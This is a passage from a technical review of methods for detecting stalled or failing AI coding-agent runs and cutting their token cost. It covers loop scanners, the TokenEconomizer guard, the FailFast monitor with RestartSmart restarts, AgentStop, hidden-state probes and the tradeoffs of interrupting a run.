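Hou and colleagues applied IAL-Scan to 6,549 Python repositories that each had at least one GitHub star and together contained 33.4 million lines of code. The analysis produced 340 candidates, which the model reduced to 74. Two of the researchers then read the code for each case and confirmed 68 loops in 47 projects, a precision of 91.9%. The six false alarms had effective limits that were hard to trace, such as a framework's default of three iterations.

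Retries without a limit were the most common problem (17 cases), followed by unlimited tool calls (16) and conversations between agents without a turn cap (14). One confirmed case was in a virtual assistant published by Nvidia. Whenever the model returned an empty answer, the program added "Respond with a real output." to the conversation and tried again, with no limit on attempts.

The precision figure doesn't measure how many loops IAL-Scan missed. Hou and colleagues found seven missed loops by checking what two other methods had reported, and there may be more, so the 47 affected projects are a minimum. The model's filtering also varied, keeping 68, 64 and 60 of the confirmed loops in three runs on the same 340 candidates.

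Codex, one of the other methods, had three minutes to examine each project. It found 50 of the 68 confirmed loops but timed out or failed on 75 of the 264 projects in the comparison. The test favours IAL-Scan because all 68 loops were ones that IAL-Scan had found. The researchers also confirmed the loops by reading code, so the study doesn't show how often the loops run out of control in practice.

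IAL-Scan can detect that an agent program lacks a limit, but not that the agent's work is pointless. Hou and colleagues exclude pointless work that can't be inferred from the code. A harness with an effective 80-turn cap would pass the check, but the parser run could still use all 80 turns and process 7.1 million tokens without fixing the bug.

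## Detecting repeated edits that do not converge

A rule that looks for identical actions will not catch nine different edits to one file. To catch them, a harness has to check the results of the edits. One sign that is easy to detect is an old error that comes back after the code has changed. TokenEconomizer, the Microsoft and Berkeley controller whose turn budget an earlier section described, includes a guard that uses this sign. It monitors Claude Code, Codex or GitHub Copilot CLI from outside, and can tell the agent to try something else or end the run.

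### Most runs repeat a failure

Li and colleagues took their turn counts for Matplotlib and Sphinx from a profile of 60 Claude Code runs with Opus 4.8 on six Python projects. The ten failed runs accounted for 32% of the spending, so a failed run cost, on average, about 2.4 times as much as a successful one.

In 45 of the 60 runs, at least one failure signature came back. Most of these runs still succeeded.

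**Repeated failure signatures in the 60 profiled runs**

| | Succeeded | Failed | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated a signature | 36 | 9 | 20% |
| Never repeated one | 14 | 1 | 7% |
| All runs | 50 | 10 | 17% |

Flagging every run that shows repetition would catch nine of the ten failures, but it would also flag 36 of the 50 successes, a false-alarm rate of 72%. Flagged runs fail 20% of the time, only slightly more often than the 17% rate for all runs. Runs without repetition appear safer, with one failure in 15, but a single failure is too few to estimate their failure rate reliably.

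Successful runs repeat failures because a test keeps failing with the same error until the agent finds the fix. Some repeats have nothing to do with the bug. In one series of SymPy tasks, all 57 runs that tried to use pytest got an error because the environment didn't have it, and an agent that tried the command twice would repeat a signature.

About 51% of all spending came after a run's first repeated signature, and more than half of that was in runs that went on to succeed. Ending every run at its first repeated signature would cut spending by about half, but would keep only 14 of the 50 solved tasks. Ending only the runs that would later fail would save at most about a quarter. The spending figures are rough because Li and colleagues spread each run's cost evenly over its tool calls, although later calls cost more.

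### Rules that open the trigger

After every tool call in TokenEconomizer, an ordinary program updates its counts of repeated commands and errors, edits to the same file, different files edited, and repeated test failures. A repeated signature, a high density of errors or a run longer than its budget can trigger only a further check, in which the guard may consult a model.

The paper gives no thresholds for opening the trigger, but one repetition can't be enough. Three quarters of the profiled runs contained a repetition, yet in the later experiments with the same agent and model, the guard consulted its judge only about 79 times per 277 tasks.

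Counting edits per file is a coarse way to measure churn. *Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026) offers a finer one, the share of a turn's edits that land on code the agent has already changed. If *C*ₜ is the set of code elements changed in turn *t*, and *H*ₜ₋₁ the set of those changed in any earlier turn, the share is

*R*ₜ = |*C*ₜ ∩ *H*ₜ₋₁| / |*C*ₜ|.

If all nine edits in the parser run rewrite the same function, *R* is 0 for the first edit and 1 for the other eight. If each edit repairs a different function, *R* is always 0, even though parser.py is still edited nine times. A high value needs further checking, because an agent that improves one function in several useful passes would also produce one.

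*Your Wish Is My Commit* also counts the elements that an agent deletes and later restores. An agent that alternates between a strict parser and a lenient one might well delete and restore the strict check. The count would include this if the check were its own function, but probably not if it were one line inside a larger function.

Another approach is to measure how long the agent edits without doing anything else. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) describes LivePlan, a monitor whose rule for "prolonged patching" has a threshold of seven consecutive steps in the same phase of work. In runs without the monitor, the longest such stretch averaged 5.64 steps when the agent succeeded and 7.61 when it failed.

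Long stretches of pure editing were uncommon. LivePlan observed them in 0.6% to 20.5% of runs, depending on the model and benchmark, and in only about 1% of runs with MiniMax-M2.5, which solved the most tasks. The rule would miss the parser run because reading and testing separate the edits. The agent's seven opening turns of reading come closer to triggering an alarm, because LivePlan applies the same threshold to navigation.

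Using rules to decide when to consult a model saves compute, but a failing run that triggers no rule is never sent to the model. *Cadence* (Wang, Ye et al., 2026) measured this gap for LivePlan's rules on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite. 35 of the 152 failed runs never triggered a rule. In these runs the agent had chosen the wrong code to repair, written a faulty fix or fixed only part of the problem. An agent can make any of these mistakes without repeating edits, so a guard against edit loops can't be expected to find them.

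### A judge that sees no code

While the trigger is open, the same language model that does the coding judges whether the agent is stuck or still making progress. It reads a digest with the running counts, the last 24 actions and the run's length compared with its budget. The digest includes commands, names of edited files and error signatures, but no file contents and no task description.

The prompt instructs the judge to let the agent continue if there is any sign of progress and to give a confident "stuck" verdict only for a clear, repetitive dead end. The guard acts only when the judge's confidence is at least 0.7. It calls the judge at most once every five turns, and each time the judge finds the run productive, the interval grows by five turns, up to 20.

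Cadence, the monitor built by Wang and colleagues, has a similar schedule. It first inspects after five steps and lengthens the interval by two steps after each reassuring inspection. When the interval grew by four or six steps instead, the share of solved tasks fell from 42.3% to 37.0% and 34.0%, respectively. This result may not carry over to TokenEconomizer, because Cadence gives advice at every inspection, so fewer inspections also meant less advice. It is still a reason for caution about an interval that grows by five steps.

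Liu and colleagues argue that a model that has to both diagnose a run and recommend a correction has an incentive to find something wrong, and may derail an agent that was on track. LivePlan therefore uses fixed rules to judge the run and a model only to write advice.

TokenEconomizer has a model judge whether the agent is stuck, but partly avoids this problem by using separate calls to deliver the verdict and write the message to the agent. Every redirect requires a "stuck" verdict, so the paper's counts imply that the judge still gave one in at least 37% of its calls with Opus 4.8 and 41% with Sonnet 5. Li and colleagues do not report how often those verdicts were right.

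### One redirect, then the end

After a confident "stuck" verdict, another model call writes the agent a message of two to four sentences. The message must name the pattern in the agent's recent actions and suggest a materially different next step, such as considering another file or rereading what the failing test expects. It must not include a guess at the solution or tell the agent to give up.

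The controller delivers the message by restarting the agent program in the same container. The new prompt contains the redirect, and the agent's edits remain on disk. If the failure pattern comes back and the judge again finds the agent stuck, the controller ends the run.

In one Sphinx task, Claude Code with Opus 4.8 made 11 edits to one file in its first 18 turns without running a test, and the same failure repeated three times. The judge called the agent stuck with a confidence of 0.72, just enough to trigger a redirect, which noted that none of the edits had been verified. The agent then looked at the existing tests, ran them, and finished after 31 turns with all seven passing.

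Without TokenEconomizer, the same agent also solved the task, but it took 42 turns and edited that file 18 times. The difference could be due to chance, because each setup was run only once.

Restarting the program may also save tokens independently of the advice. The paper suggests that the new session starts with an empty conversation. Based on the parser run's token figures, turns 32 to 75 would use 5,060,000 tokens in the old conversation and 2,332,000 in a new one, even if the agent continued exactly as before. In practice, the agent would have to reread some files, which would reduce the saving. The experiments don't separate the effect of the advice from that of the shorter prompt.

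### The forced stop

A judge that kept finding the run productive could let it continue indefinitely. TokenEconomizer therefore has a last limit that the judge can't overrule. The controller ends a run that has reached 2.5 times its turn budget if three conditions hold at once:

- The agent has edited one file at least four times, or has edited at least three files.
- At least six tool outputs have been errors.
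- At least 20% of the failing outputs repeat an earlier failure signature.

Without the length requirement, these three conditions also describe a lot of ordinary debugging. Any change that touches three files meets the first one. In the invented refactoring run, all three could hold by the sixth test run if two of the failing outputs repeated a signature, yet the agent finishes two test runs later. The length requirement protects such a run because the forced stop comes only at a little over three times the 90th percentile of earlier successful runs.

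That protection depends on how well the budget is set. On a task from the data library xarray, the controller had learned a budget of 10.25 turns and ended the run after 25. By then the agent had edited the same file seven times and received 14 error outputs, and the same failure had repeated three times. If the rule counted all 14 as failing outputs, the three repeats made up 21% of them, just above the limit.

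The stop did no harm here, because the unguarded agent failed the same task after 32 turns. But the typical successful run on Sphinx took more than 25 turns. If a project's first tasks are easy, the budget will be short, and the forced stop could interrupt the first hard task while the agent is still making progress. For a benchmark with short series of tasks, Li and colleagues used a fixed budget of 30 turns until five tasks had passed, which reduces this risk.

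The controller also needs a record of which earlier runs succeeded. In the experiments, the benchmark's grader provided this. A company using the guard on its own code would need another signal, such as whether a developer accepted the change, which might arrive days later.

### The parser run with a budget of 30 turns

In the parser run, the agent makes its fourth edit to parser.py at turn 20. Signature A first recurs at turn 17, when one of three failing outputs is a repeat, and the share of repeats stays above 20% from then on. The sixth failing output occurs at turn 29, so all three conditions hold from that turn. The no-improvement rule with *k* = 4 also triggers at turn 29.

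However, the forced stop does not happen until turn 75. Beyond turn 41, the table extends the run in the same pattern, assuming that the trigger fires only when the run exceeds its budget and that the judge finds the run productive every time.

**The guard on the extended parser run (constructed example)**

| Event | Turn | Edits so far | Tokens processed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three stall conditions hold | 29 | 6 | 1,102,000 |
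| First call to the judge | 31 | 6 | 1,240,000 |
| Second call | 41 | 9 | 2,050,000 |
| Third call | 56 | 13 | 3,640,000 |
| Forced stop | 75 | 17 | 6,300,000 |

Whether the run ends before the forced stop depends on the judge. If the judge returned "stuck" at turn 31 and again at the earliest opportunity, the run would end at turn 36. Each wrong "productive" verdict wastes more tokens than the last, because the interval between checks and the prompt both keep growing. A wrong verdict at turn 31 would waste 810,000 tokens before the next check, and one at turn 56 would waste 2,660,000 before the forced stop.

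The judge's answer is hard to predict. The prompt gives "changing failures" as an example of real progress, and the failure signature in the parser run changes at every test run. The digest also omits the number of failing tests, so the judge couldn't distinguish the results at turns 25 and 33. Both have signature A, but six tests fail at turn 25 and five at turn 33.

However, the last 24 actions always include six test runs in this pattern, so the alternation between A and B is visible. A harness could help the judge by adding the best test result so far to the digest, along with the turn when the agent reached it. At turn 31, the digest would then show that the agent had got down to four failures at turn 13 and had not improved since.

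### What the guard saved on its own

Li and colleagues ran Claude Code on 277 SWE-bench tasks, three times with only the guard switched on and three times unmodified. The cost includes the guard's own model calls, and the figures after ± are standard deviations over the three runs.

**The failure-loop guard alone**

| Model | Change in cost | Solved without the guard | Solved with the guard |
|---|---|---|---|
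| Sonnet 5 | −7.1% ± 2.2 | 74.7% ± 1.3 | 76.2% ± 0.9 |
| Opus 4.8 | −5.4% ± 1.8 | 74.0% ± 0.6 | 72.6% ± 0.5 |

The savings are about three times their spread between repetitions, so they are probably real. The effect on solved tasks is less clear. With the guard, Sonnet 5 solved about four more of the 277 tasks, and Opus 4.8 solved about four fewer. The gain is barely larger than Sonnet 5's spread between repetitions, while the loss is more than twice Opus 4.8's spread. Three repetitions are too few to settle the question, but the guard may well have prevented Opus 4.8 from solving a few tasks.

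If it did, lowering that model's reasoning effort from high to medium was a better way to save money. This cut the cost by 16.8% and the share of solved tasks by 1.8 percentage points, while the guard saved a third as much and lost 1.4 points. With Sonnet 5, the guard was the better option, because medium effort saved 26.6% but lost 4.7 points.

The paper's appendix gives the number of interventions for each series of tasks, where each series comes from a single project. Across all six projects, the totals are about 26 redirects and 8 stops with Sonnet 5, and 29 redirects and 10 stops with Opus 4.8. The appendix doesn't give the number of stops that were forced.

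The unmodified agent fails about 70 of the 277 tasks. Even if every run the guard stopped was going to fail, it stopped only about one failing run in seven. Some of the others may have succeeded after a redirect, but most must have ended without the guard intervening. This limits what any loop detector can save on such a benchmark, since it can't shorten a run that the agent ends itself by submitting a wrong patch.

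### Where the rest of the saving came from

The complete TokenEconomizer cut costs by 23.6% with Sonnet 5 and 30.9% with Opus 4.8. Besides the guard, it removes tools the agent doesn't need and adds short notes about the project to the prompt. On its own, removing tools saved 13.2% and 17.7%, and the notes saved 11.8% and 14.3%.

These two methods save more because they act from the first turn of a task, while the guard redirects only about one run in ten. Claude Code sends descriptions of 23 tools to the model with every request. In the profile, no project used more than seven of them, and three tools accounted for 98% of all tool calls. With every tool loaded, the first request of a Django task contained 42,000 to 46,000 tokens before the agent had read any files. Each description that the controller removes also shortens every later request.

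Each note records a single fact, such as how to run SymPy's tests without pytest. On one task, an agent with that note needed 11 turns instead of 15 because it didn't have to find a working test command by trial and error. Such notes also prevent some repeated errors that would count towards the guard's trigger.

The three savings overlap, so they don't add up to the total. If removing tools and adding notes worked independently, together they would save 23.4% with Sonnet 5 and 29.5% with Opus 4.8. That is nearly as much as the complete system saves, so the guard would add little. This is only an estimate, because Li and colleagues did not run the system with only the guard switched off.

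An average over benchmark tasks may also understate the value of such a guard. The benchmark agents usually finished within a few dozen turns, whether or not they had solved the task. Albergotti's agent kept reviewing the same data for days, and one such run can cost more than a guard would save on hundreds of ordinary tasks.

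## Predicting failure early and restarting the run

TokenEconomizer's guard reacts to visible trouble, such as a recurring error, but most failing runs ended without triggering it. A monitor can instead learn from thousands of finished runs what failing runs tend to look like partway through. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, August 2026) describes such a monitor, called FailFast. It is paired with RestartSmart, which starts a new attempt after an alarm and controls what carries over from the old one.

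### What FailFast reads

FailFast is a language model with 0.6 billion parameters. It needs about 2 GB of graphics memory and adds between 0.1% and 0.6% to the computation of the agents it monitors. At each check, it reads the issue and the last eight turns, including the agent's thoughts, commands and tool outputs. It also reads the latest turn that changed the code, if that turn is older. Because it needs only this text, FailFast can monitor commercial models whose internals are hidden.

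Both the issue and the recent turns help the monitor predict failure. With the false-alarm rate limited to 15%, the monitor caught 58.1% of the failing runs of Qwen3.6-27B, the main model in the experiments. It caught 44.9% without the recent turns and 48.5% without the issue. In most settings, giving the monitor sixteen turns instead of eight did not improve it, and neither did using a monitor with 4 billion parameters.

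### Labels from replayed runs

To train and test the monitor, Wang and colleagues made 11 runs of Qwen3.6-27B on each of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, using the mini-swe-agent harness with at most 100 turns per run. They used the runs on 350 issues for training, 50 for validation and 100 for the final test.

The simplest label for a turn is the final result of its run. But then every turn of a failed run counts as a failure, including those before the agent made its mistake. Wang and colleagues therefore added a label that changes during the run. A program repeats the agent's shell commands in a fresh copy of the project, extracts the code change after each edit and runs the benchmark's tests on it. If *n* tests have to change from failing to passing, and *m*ₜ of them pass after turn *t*, the fail-to-pass score is

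*g*ₜ = *m*ₜ/*n*.

A turn without an edit keeps the previous score. If the agent undoes all its changes, the score returns to zero.

Suppose the six failing tests in the parser run were the benchmark's tests. The score would be 0 after the first edit, peak at 2/6 after the second and fall to 1/6 after the third. Turn 12 would therefore get a better label than turn 40, even though both are in the same failed run. FailFast can't run these tests on a new issue, so it learns to estimate the score from the text.

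The training also uses pairs of runs on the same issue, one successful and one failed, cut off at a similar point. The monitor is trained to rate the successful run higher, which it can't do from the issue's difficulty alone because both runs share the same issue. The total training error gives the final result a weight of 1, the fail-to-pass score 0.5 and the pairs 0.25.

The replays helped mainly when few false alarms were allowed. In a test on the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, they raised the share of failing runs caught from 35.5% to 41.7% at a 5% false-alarm rate. At a 25% rate, the monitor caught slightly more failing runs without them (72.2% versus 70.3%).

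### From a score to an alarm

FailFast first converts its raw prediction into a probability, using a curve fitted to the results of earlier runs. It then calculates the risk of failure as

*p* = σ(*w*₁*v* + *w*₂*g* + *w*₃*φ* + *b*).

Here *v* is the converted prediction, *g* the estimated fail-to-pass score and *φ* the share of the 100 turns already used. The weights *w* and the constant *b* come from earlier runs, and the function σ turns the sum into a number between 0 and 1. Little progress therefore indicates a higher risk late in a run than early on.

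FailFast stops a run only after more than one high value. It ignores the first 20 turns, then counts each value above a threshold as a vote. Depending on the chosen rule, the alarm goes off after a set number of votes in total or in a row. For each permitted false-alarm rate, a search selects the threshold and number of votes that catch the most failing runs.

The two ways of counting votes can give different results. Suppose the risk in the parser run is above the threshold at turns 25 to 28 and again at turns 33 to 36, after test runs with worse results. A rule that requires six votes in total raises the alarm at turn 34. A rule that requires six in a row never raises it, because the test results improve every eight turns.

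The monitor's eight-turn window also leaves out earlier test results. At turn 29 of the parser run, the window contains only two test runs, with six failures and then four. This looks like progress, even though the agent already had four failures at turn 13.

### Comparison with AgentStop and a turn count

Pham, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2026), in *AgentStop*, had earlier built a monitor for agents that run on a laptop, where wasted work drains the battery. Their coding agent used about twice as much energy on a failed run as on a successful one, roughly 3% of a large laptop battery.

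AgentStop assumes that a model assigns lower probabilities to its own tokens when it is struggling. For each turn, it records the ten lowest token probabilities, the number of tokens, and the overlap with the previous turn. A set of decision trees uses these to predict whether the run will succeed. In the original design, it makes this prediction once, at a turn chosen in advance. At turn 5, it reduced wasted energy by 18% to 19% and stopped less than 5% of the runs that would have succeeded. However, the agent solved only 18.8% of the tasks, so about four in five runs stopped at random would also have failed.

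AgentStop generally performed better when Wang and colleagues let it check at every turn. They also compared it with a control that uses only the number of turns taken, which amounts to a turn cap set as low as the permitted false-alarm rate allows.

**Three monitors on 500 test runs of Qwen3.6-27B**

| Monitor | Permitted false-alarm rate | Failing runs caught | Stopped runs that would have failed | Tokens saved |
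|---|---|---|---|---|
| FailFast | 5% | 30.5% | 76.1% | 20.4% |
| AgentStop | 5% | 21.0% | 68.6% | 12.5% |
| Turn count | 5% | 19.8% | 67.3% | 11.4% |
| FailFast | 25% | 68.3% | 58.8% | 49.0% |
| AgentStop | 25% | 54.5% | 52.3% | 37.2% |
| Turn count | 25% | 50.9% | 51.8% | 33.7% |

The stricter setting gives a fair comparison because each of the three monitors wrongly stopped 16 successful runs. FailFast caught 51 of the 167 failing runs, AgentStop caught 35, and the turn count caught 33. A simple cap on turns caught nearly two thirds as many failures as the trained monitor FailFast.

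Wang and colleagues chose the thresholds and voting rules using predictions for the test runs themselves, which could make the results look too good. When they fitted the rules on some issues and tested them on others, the results were nearly identical.

FailFast also worked on models it had not been trained on. At the 5% setting, it saved 14.6% of tokens on Gemma 4 31B, 15.7% on Qwen3.5-9B and 16.0% on Gemini 3 Flash, while the turn count saved 10.0% to 12.0%. On Qwen3.5-9B, both methods caught 34.7% of failing runs, so FailFast's advantage came entirely from stopping them earlier. AgentStop couldn't monitor Gemini 3 Flash because Google's interface doesn't provide the token probabilities it needs.

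### Why a quarter of the stopped runs would have succeeded

A 5% false-alarm rate sounds as if 95% of alarms were correct. But the 5% refers to successful runs, and Qwen3.6-27B succeeds twice as often as it fails. If *s* is the success rate without a monitor, *r* the share of failing runs caught and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are correct, called the precision, is

(1 − *s*)*r* / ((1 − *s*)*r* + *sf*).

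With *s* = 0.666, *r* = 0.305 and *f* = 0.05, this gives about 75%. In the actual test of 500 runs, FailFast stopped 51 of the 167 failing runs and 16 of the 333 successful ones, so 24% of the runs it stopped would have succeeded.

The monitor's precision would be lower for a stronger agent. If the agent solved 90% of its tasks and the other two rates stayed the same, only about 40% of the alarms would be correct. Developers who switch a harness to a better model therefore need to check the monitor's precision again, even if its false-alarm rate hasn't changed.

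Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *StopLoss*, provide a formula for whether such a monitor saves money. If it avoids a share *a* of the execution cost, adds a share *m* for its own checks and loses a share *f* of the successful runs, it multiplies the cost per solved task by

(1 − *a* + *m*)/(1 − *f*).

Token use per solved task falls only if *a* is greater than *m* + *f*. FailFast at the 5% setting reduces it by about 16%. Using the turn count reduces it by 7% and requires no training.

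The formula also shows why a small monitor makes sense. Liang and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol as a judge on 425 runs. Its checks cost $33.20, more than the $28.44 it cost to run all the agents to the end, so even a perfect judge would have cost more than it saved.

### A new conversation with the old code

When FailFast raises an alarm, the harness can record a failure and save the remaining tokens. RestartSmart instead uses some of them for another attempt by the same model. The new run starts with the original code, an empty conversation and a new turn budget.

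RestartSmart gives the new agent the old run's code changes as a patch, with commands to view, apply and remove it. The patch isn't applied at the start, and the agent doesn't have to use it. The prompt warns that the changes may be correct, incomplete or wrong, and tells the agent to reproduce the issue before applying them.

Wang and colleagues chose not to give the new agent a summary of the old run because they noticed that long summaries led it to repeat the same faulty reasoning. Code is easier to test than an explanation, and a failed attempt can leave code that is nearly right. *SWE-Residual* (2026) collects 198 examples of work that agents submitted as complete but that failed the final tests. In the part built from the benchmark DeepSWE, 53.3% of the examples failed only one to three tests. Those agents had finished their attempts, however, and code from an interrupted run will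 often be further from a solution.

Partly for this reason, RestartSmart waits before taking the code after an alarm. It lets the old agent continue to its next edit and then for five turns without another edit, so that the patch isn't half finished. This matters most for false alarms. At the 25% setting, restarts with the code from the moment of the alarm failed on 18.8% of the runs that would have succeeded, compared with 8.8% for restarts after the wait.

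In the parser run, the agent edits parser.py every four turns, so five turns never pass without an edit and the wait would not end as intended. A live harness would therefore also need a limit on how long it waits. The patch might be misleading too, since it would contain only changes to parser.py even if the fault were in the tokenizer.

### Gains and losses from restarting

The 25% setting produces more alarms, so RestartSmart has more failures to repair. FailFast stopped 194 of the 500 runs, of which 114 would have failed and 80 succeeded. The table compares RestartSmart with a restart from nothing, in which the new agent gets neither the conversation nor the code. The counts follow from the percentages that Wang and colleagues report.

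**Restarting the 194 stopped runs of Qwen3.6-27B**

| | RestartSmart | Restart from nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Would have failed, solved after the restart | 33 of 114 (28.9%) | 23 of 114 (20.2%) |
| Would have succeeded, lost after the restart | 7 of 80 (8.8%) | 22 of 80 (27.5%) |
| Net change in solved runs | +26 | +1 |
| Success rate on all 500 runs (66.6% before) | 71.8% | 66.8% |
| Additional tokens | 43.8% | 18.2% |

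RestartSmart's advantage is 25 runs, of which 10 come from repairing more failures and 15 from losing fewer successes. The smaller loss of successes makes sense if the agent was about to succeed when the alarm went off, because the patch may then already contain the correct fix.

RestartSmart solved 7.8% more runs but used 43.8% more tokens, so it used a third more tokens per solved run. Each additional solved run took about as many tokens as eight average runs. At the 10% setting, the success rate rose to 69.8% with 30.3% more tokens. FailFast without the restart is the better choice for someone who mainly wants to save money.

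The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the old code alone, because RestartSmart also used more tokens than the restart from nothing. Much of that difference in tokens came from waiting for the old agent to finish its edits. A restart from nothing with the same total token budget would be a fairer comparison.

The results for the other models are less clear. RestartSmart raised the success rate of Qwen3.5-9B from 48.2% to 52.2% and that of Gemma 4 31B from 62.2% to 65.2%. On these models, it beat restarting from scratch by only 1.2 to 2.2 points, which could be due to chance. The 500 test runs cover just 100 issues, with five runs each, but the statistical tests treat the runs as independent, so the real uncertainty is probably larger than reported.

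### Bad runs or hard tasks

Restarting from scratch helps only if the monitor stops runs that are going badly on tasks the agent could solve. If it stops runs because the task is hard, the new run will probably fail too. In the table, 80 of the 194 stopped runs would have succeeded if FailFast had let them continue, and 81 succeeded after restarting from scratch. The stopped runs were therefore about as likely to succeed as new attempts at the same issues, which suggests that at this setting FailFast mostly detected hard issues.

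There is more evidence of bad runs at the 10% setting, at least with the weaker model. Of the 167 Qwen3.5-9B runs that FailFast stopped, 24 would have succeeded if they had continued, and 37 succeeded after restarting from scratch. With Qwen3.6-27B, restarting raised the number of successes only from 33 to 36, out of 109 stopped runs.

Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, explain how a monitor can look accurate without detecting bad runs. In their example, an agent solves one Django task in nine of ten attempts and another in only one of ten. A predictor given only these rates ranks successful runs above failed ones in 90% of pairs, counting ties as half, but it cannot distinguish between two runs of the same task.

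In *Continue or Restart?*, Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor adapted from FailFast. They trained it on final results and gave it 32,406 OpenHands runs, each cut off after 20,000 tokens. Given a successful and a failed run of the same task, it ranked the successful one higher 50% of the time, no better than chance. In 87.5% of the runs, the agent had already used a test command by the cutoff, so the monitor had more to work with than the agent's first steps.

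They also replayed recorded runs to compare restarting with continuing, using a simpler predictor to choose which runs to stop. With a budget of 75,000 tokens shared between both attempts, restarting the lowest-scoring half of the runs solved about 5 to 8 percentage points fewer tasks than letting every run continue. Continuing solved more tasks with fewer tokens in 216 of the 224 combinations of budget, threshold and agent.

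This doesn't refute RestartSmart, which gives the new run the old code and a fresh allowance of turns. FailFast also monitors runs for longer, and good and bad runs become easier to tell apart with time. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that, in one group of runs by Llama 3 models, the share of pairs of runs on the same task ranked correctly rose from 52% after two turns to 65% after 20. But in a replay with a fixed token budget, stopping runs after five turns increased the number of solved tasks only when a simulated monitor's accuracy reached about 84% to 93%.

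A monitor that only detects hard tasks can still save tokens, but it could do so before the run starts. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) argues that predictors should identify the cause of a failure as well as predict it. The harness's next step depends on the cause, because a new attempt may succeed after a bad run, while a task that is too hard for the model needs a stronger model or a person.

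### Reading the model's internal state

A monitor can also read the hidden states of the agent's language model. A hidden state is a long list of numbers that the model computes for each token it processes. In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on these numbers. A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results to estimate the risk of failure. This takes very little computation and doesn't require a second language model.

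Ruan and colleagues' monitor checks the agent after each of the first six rounds and stops it if the predicted risk of failure is above that round's threshold. False alarms add up over the rounds, so they choose the six thresholds together to let enough of the runs that would have succeeded pass all six checks.

The tests used a crafting game and a simulated online shop, with three models of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. With a target of keeping 95% of successful runs, the method saved 13.6% to 45.0% of the generated tokens. In the best case in the shop, probes saved 41.6%, while a monitor using only token probabilities, lengths and error messages saved 9.9%.

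They also calculate how many successful runs are needed to verify such a target. If a monitor stops none of *n* successful runs in a separate test, one can be 95% confident that it keeps at least a share of

0.05^(1/*n*)

of them in general. Confirming a false-alarm rate of at most 5% therefore takes 59 successful runs without a single false alarm, and a rate of at most 1% takes 299. This applies to runs of the same kind as those in the test. The calculation also works for FailFast or any other monitor, as long as its thresholds are fixed beforehand.

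These savings may not carry over to coding. The runs lasted at most 20 rounds, and the probes compared runs of different tasks, so they may partly have detected hard tasks rather than failing runs. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026) found that the hidden states of coding agents contain information about past and future edits. But probes that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues trained on runs from that study only weakly predicted, early on, which of two runs of the same task would fail.

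The method also needs access to the model's internals. Someone who runs an open model can get the hidden states from common serving software, but Albergotti could not have used a probe on Codex because the model ran on OpenAI's computers. A monitor like FailFast needs only the text that the agent produces.

### One benchmark, one harness, 100 turns

Wang and colleagues tested FailFast and RestartSmart only on SWE-bench Verified, with mini-swe-agent and at most 100 turns per run. The risk formula includes the turn limit, so it would need to be recalibrated for a harness that allows 1,000 turns. Eight turns would also be a much smaller part of such a run, so the monitor would be less likely to detect that the agent was repeating an earlier approach.

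StopLoss shows that even a different set of tasks can make a threshold unreliable. It uses monitors of 7 to 8 billion parameters that read the last three actions and their results. Liang and colleagues chose a threshold meant to stop at most 5% of the successful runs of GPT-5.6 Luna. It stopped 1.0% of them on SWE-bench Verified but 27.8% on Python tasks from SWE-bench Pro, although the monitor ranked runs almost equally well on both. Successful runs were longer on Pro, so each had more checks that could raise a false alarm.

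On Pro, StopLoss still reduced the cost per solved task by 24.2%. This figure doesn't show that StopLoss lost more than a quarter of the solved tasks, so a harness should report both numbers. On Verified, StopLoss kept nearly all the successful runs but caught only 5.0% of the failing ones.

Training a monitor like FailFast also requires many runs with known results, and the replay labels require tests for the correct solution. Wang and colleagues collected 5,500 runs per model. If someone produced that many runs only to train the monitor, a saving of 20.4% would offset them after about 27,000 further runs. The turn count requires only the lengths and results of past runs, so it is a sensible first choice for a new project.

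## When interrupting a run helps and when it harms

A restart gives a failing run another chance, but it throws away work from runs that would have succeeded. A redirect, which keeps the conversation and adds a message, carries a similar risk because the agent may abandon a correct fix to follow the advice, or use up its remaining turns checking something that was never wrong.

### Recoveries and disruptions

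Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, count the two effects separately. They run the same tasks with and without interruptions and compare the results. A recovery is a task that fails without interruptions and succeeds with them, and a disruption is the reverse. Let *p* be the share of tasks that fail without interruptions, *r* the share of those failures that turn into successes, and *d* the share of successes that turn into failures. Interruptions then change the success rate by

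*p*·*r* − (1 − *p*)·*d*.

The result is positive only if

*p* > *d*/(*r* + *d*).

If an interruption is as likely to rescue a failing run as to ruin a successful one, interrupting helps only when the agent would otherwise fail more than half the time.

The paper's main example is a pilot with the small model Qwen-3-8B on 50 tasks from ALFWorld, a simulation of household chores. Interruptions recovered 12% of the failures (*r*) and disrupted 56% of the successes (*d*), so the failure rate above which interrupting helps was 0.56/0.68, or 82%. The agent failed 89% of the time, and the formula gives a gain of about 4.5 percentage points in success rate. With the same *r* and *d*, an agent that failed only 30% of the time would lose about 36 points, because it has far more successes to disrupt.

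That loss is an extrapolation, and *r* and *d* can change with the tasks. In one series of 100 questions from another benchmark, HotPotQA, the same model failed 42 without interruptions. Interruptions recovered seven of those failures and disrupted 11 of the 58 successes. Although *d* was only 19%, the threshold was 53%, and the success rate fell by four points.

For the pilot itself, the formula only restates the difference between recoveries and disruptions. It can forecast results on later tasks if they resemble the pilot tasks and the pilot is large enough. At an 11% success rate, 50 tasks yield five or six successes, so one more disruption raises *d* by almost 20 points. The reported percentages suggest three runs per task, but even then *d* is estimated from about 16 successes.

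### An accurate critic that lowered success

The interruptions came from a critic, a model with 0.6 billion parameters that predicts after each action whether the run will fail. Vasudev and colleagues trained it on 7,636 steps from HotPotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, and GAIA, whose assistant tasks involve web searches and other tools. On tasks it had not seen, the critic reached an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.94, which means it had a 94% chance of rating a random example from a failed run as riskier than one from a successful run. Guessing would score 0.5.

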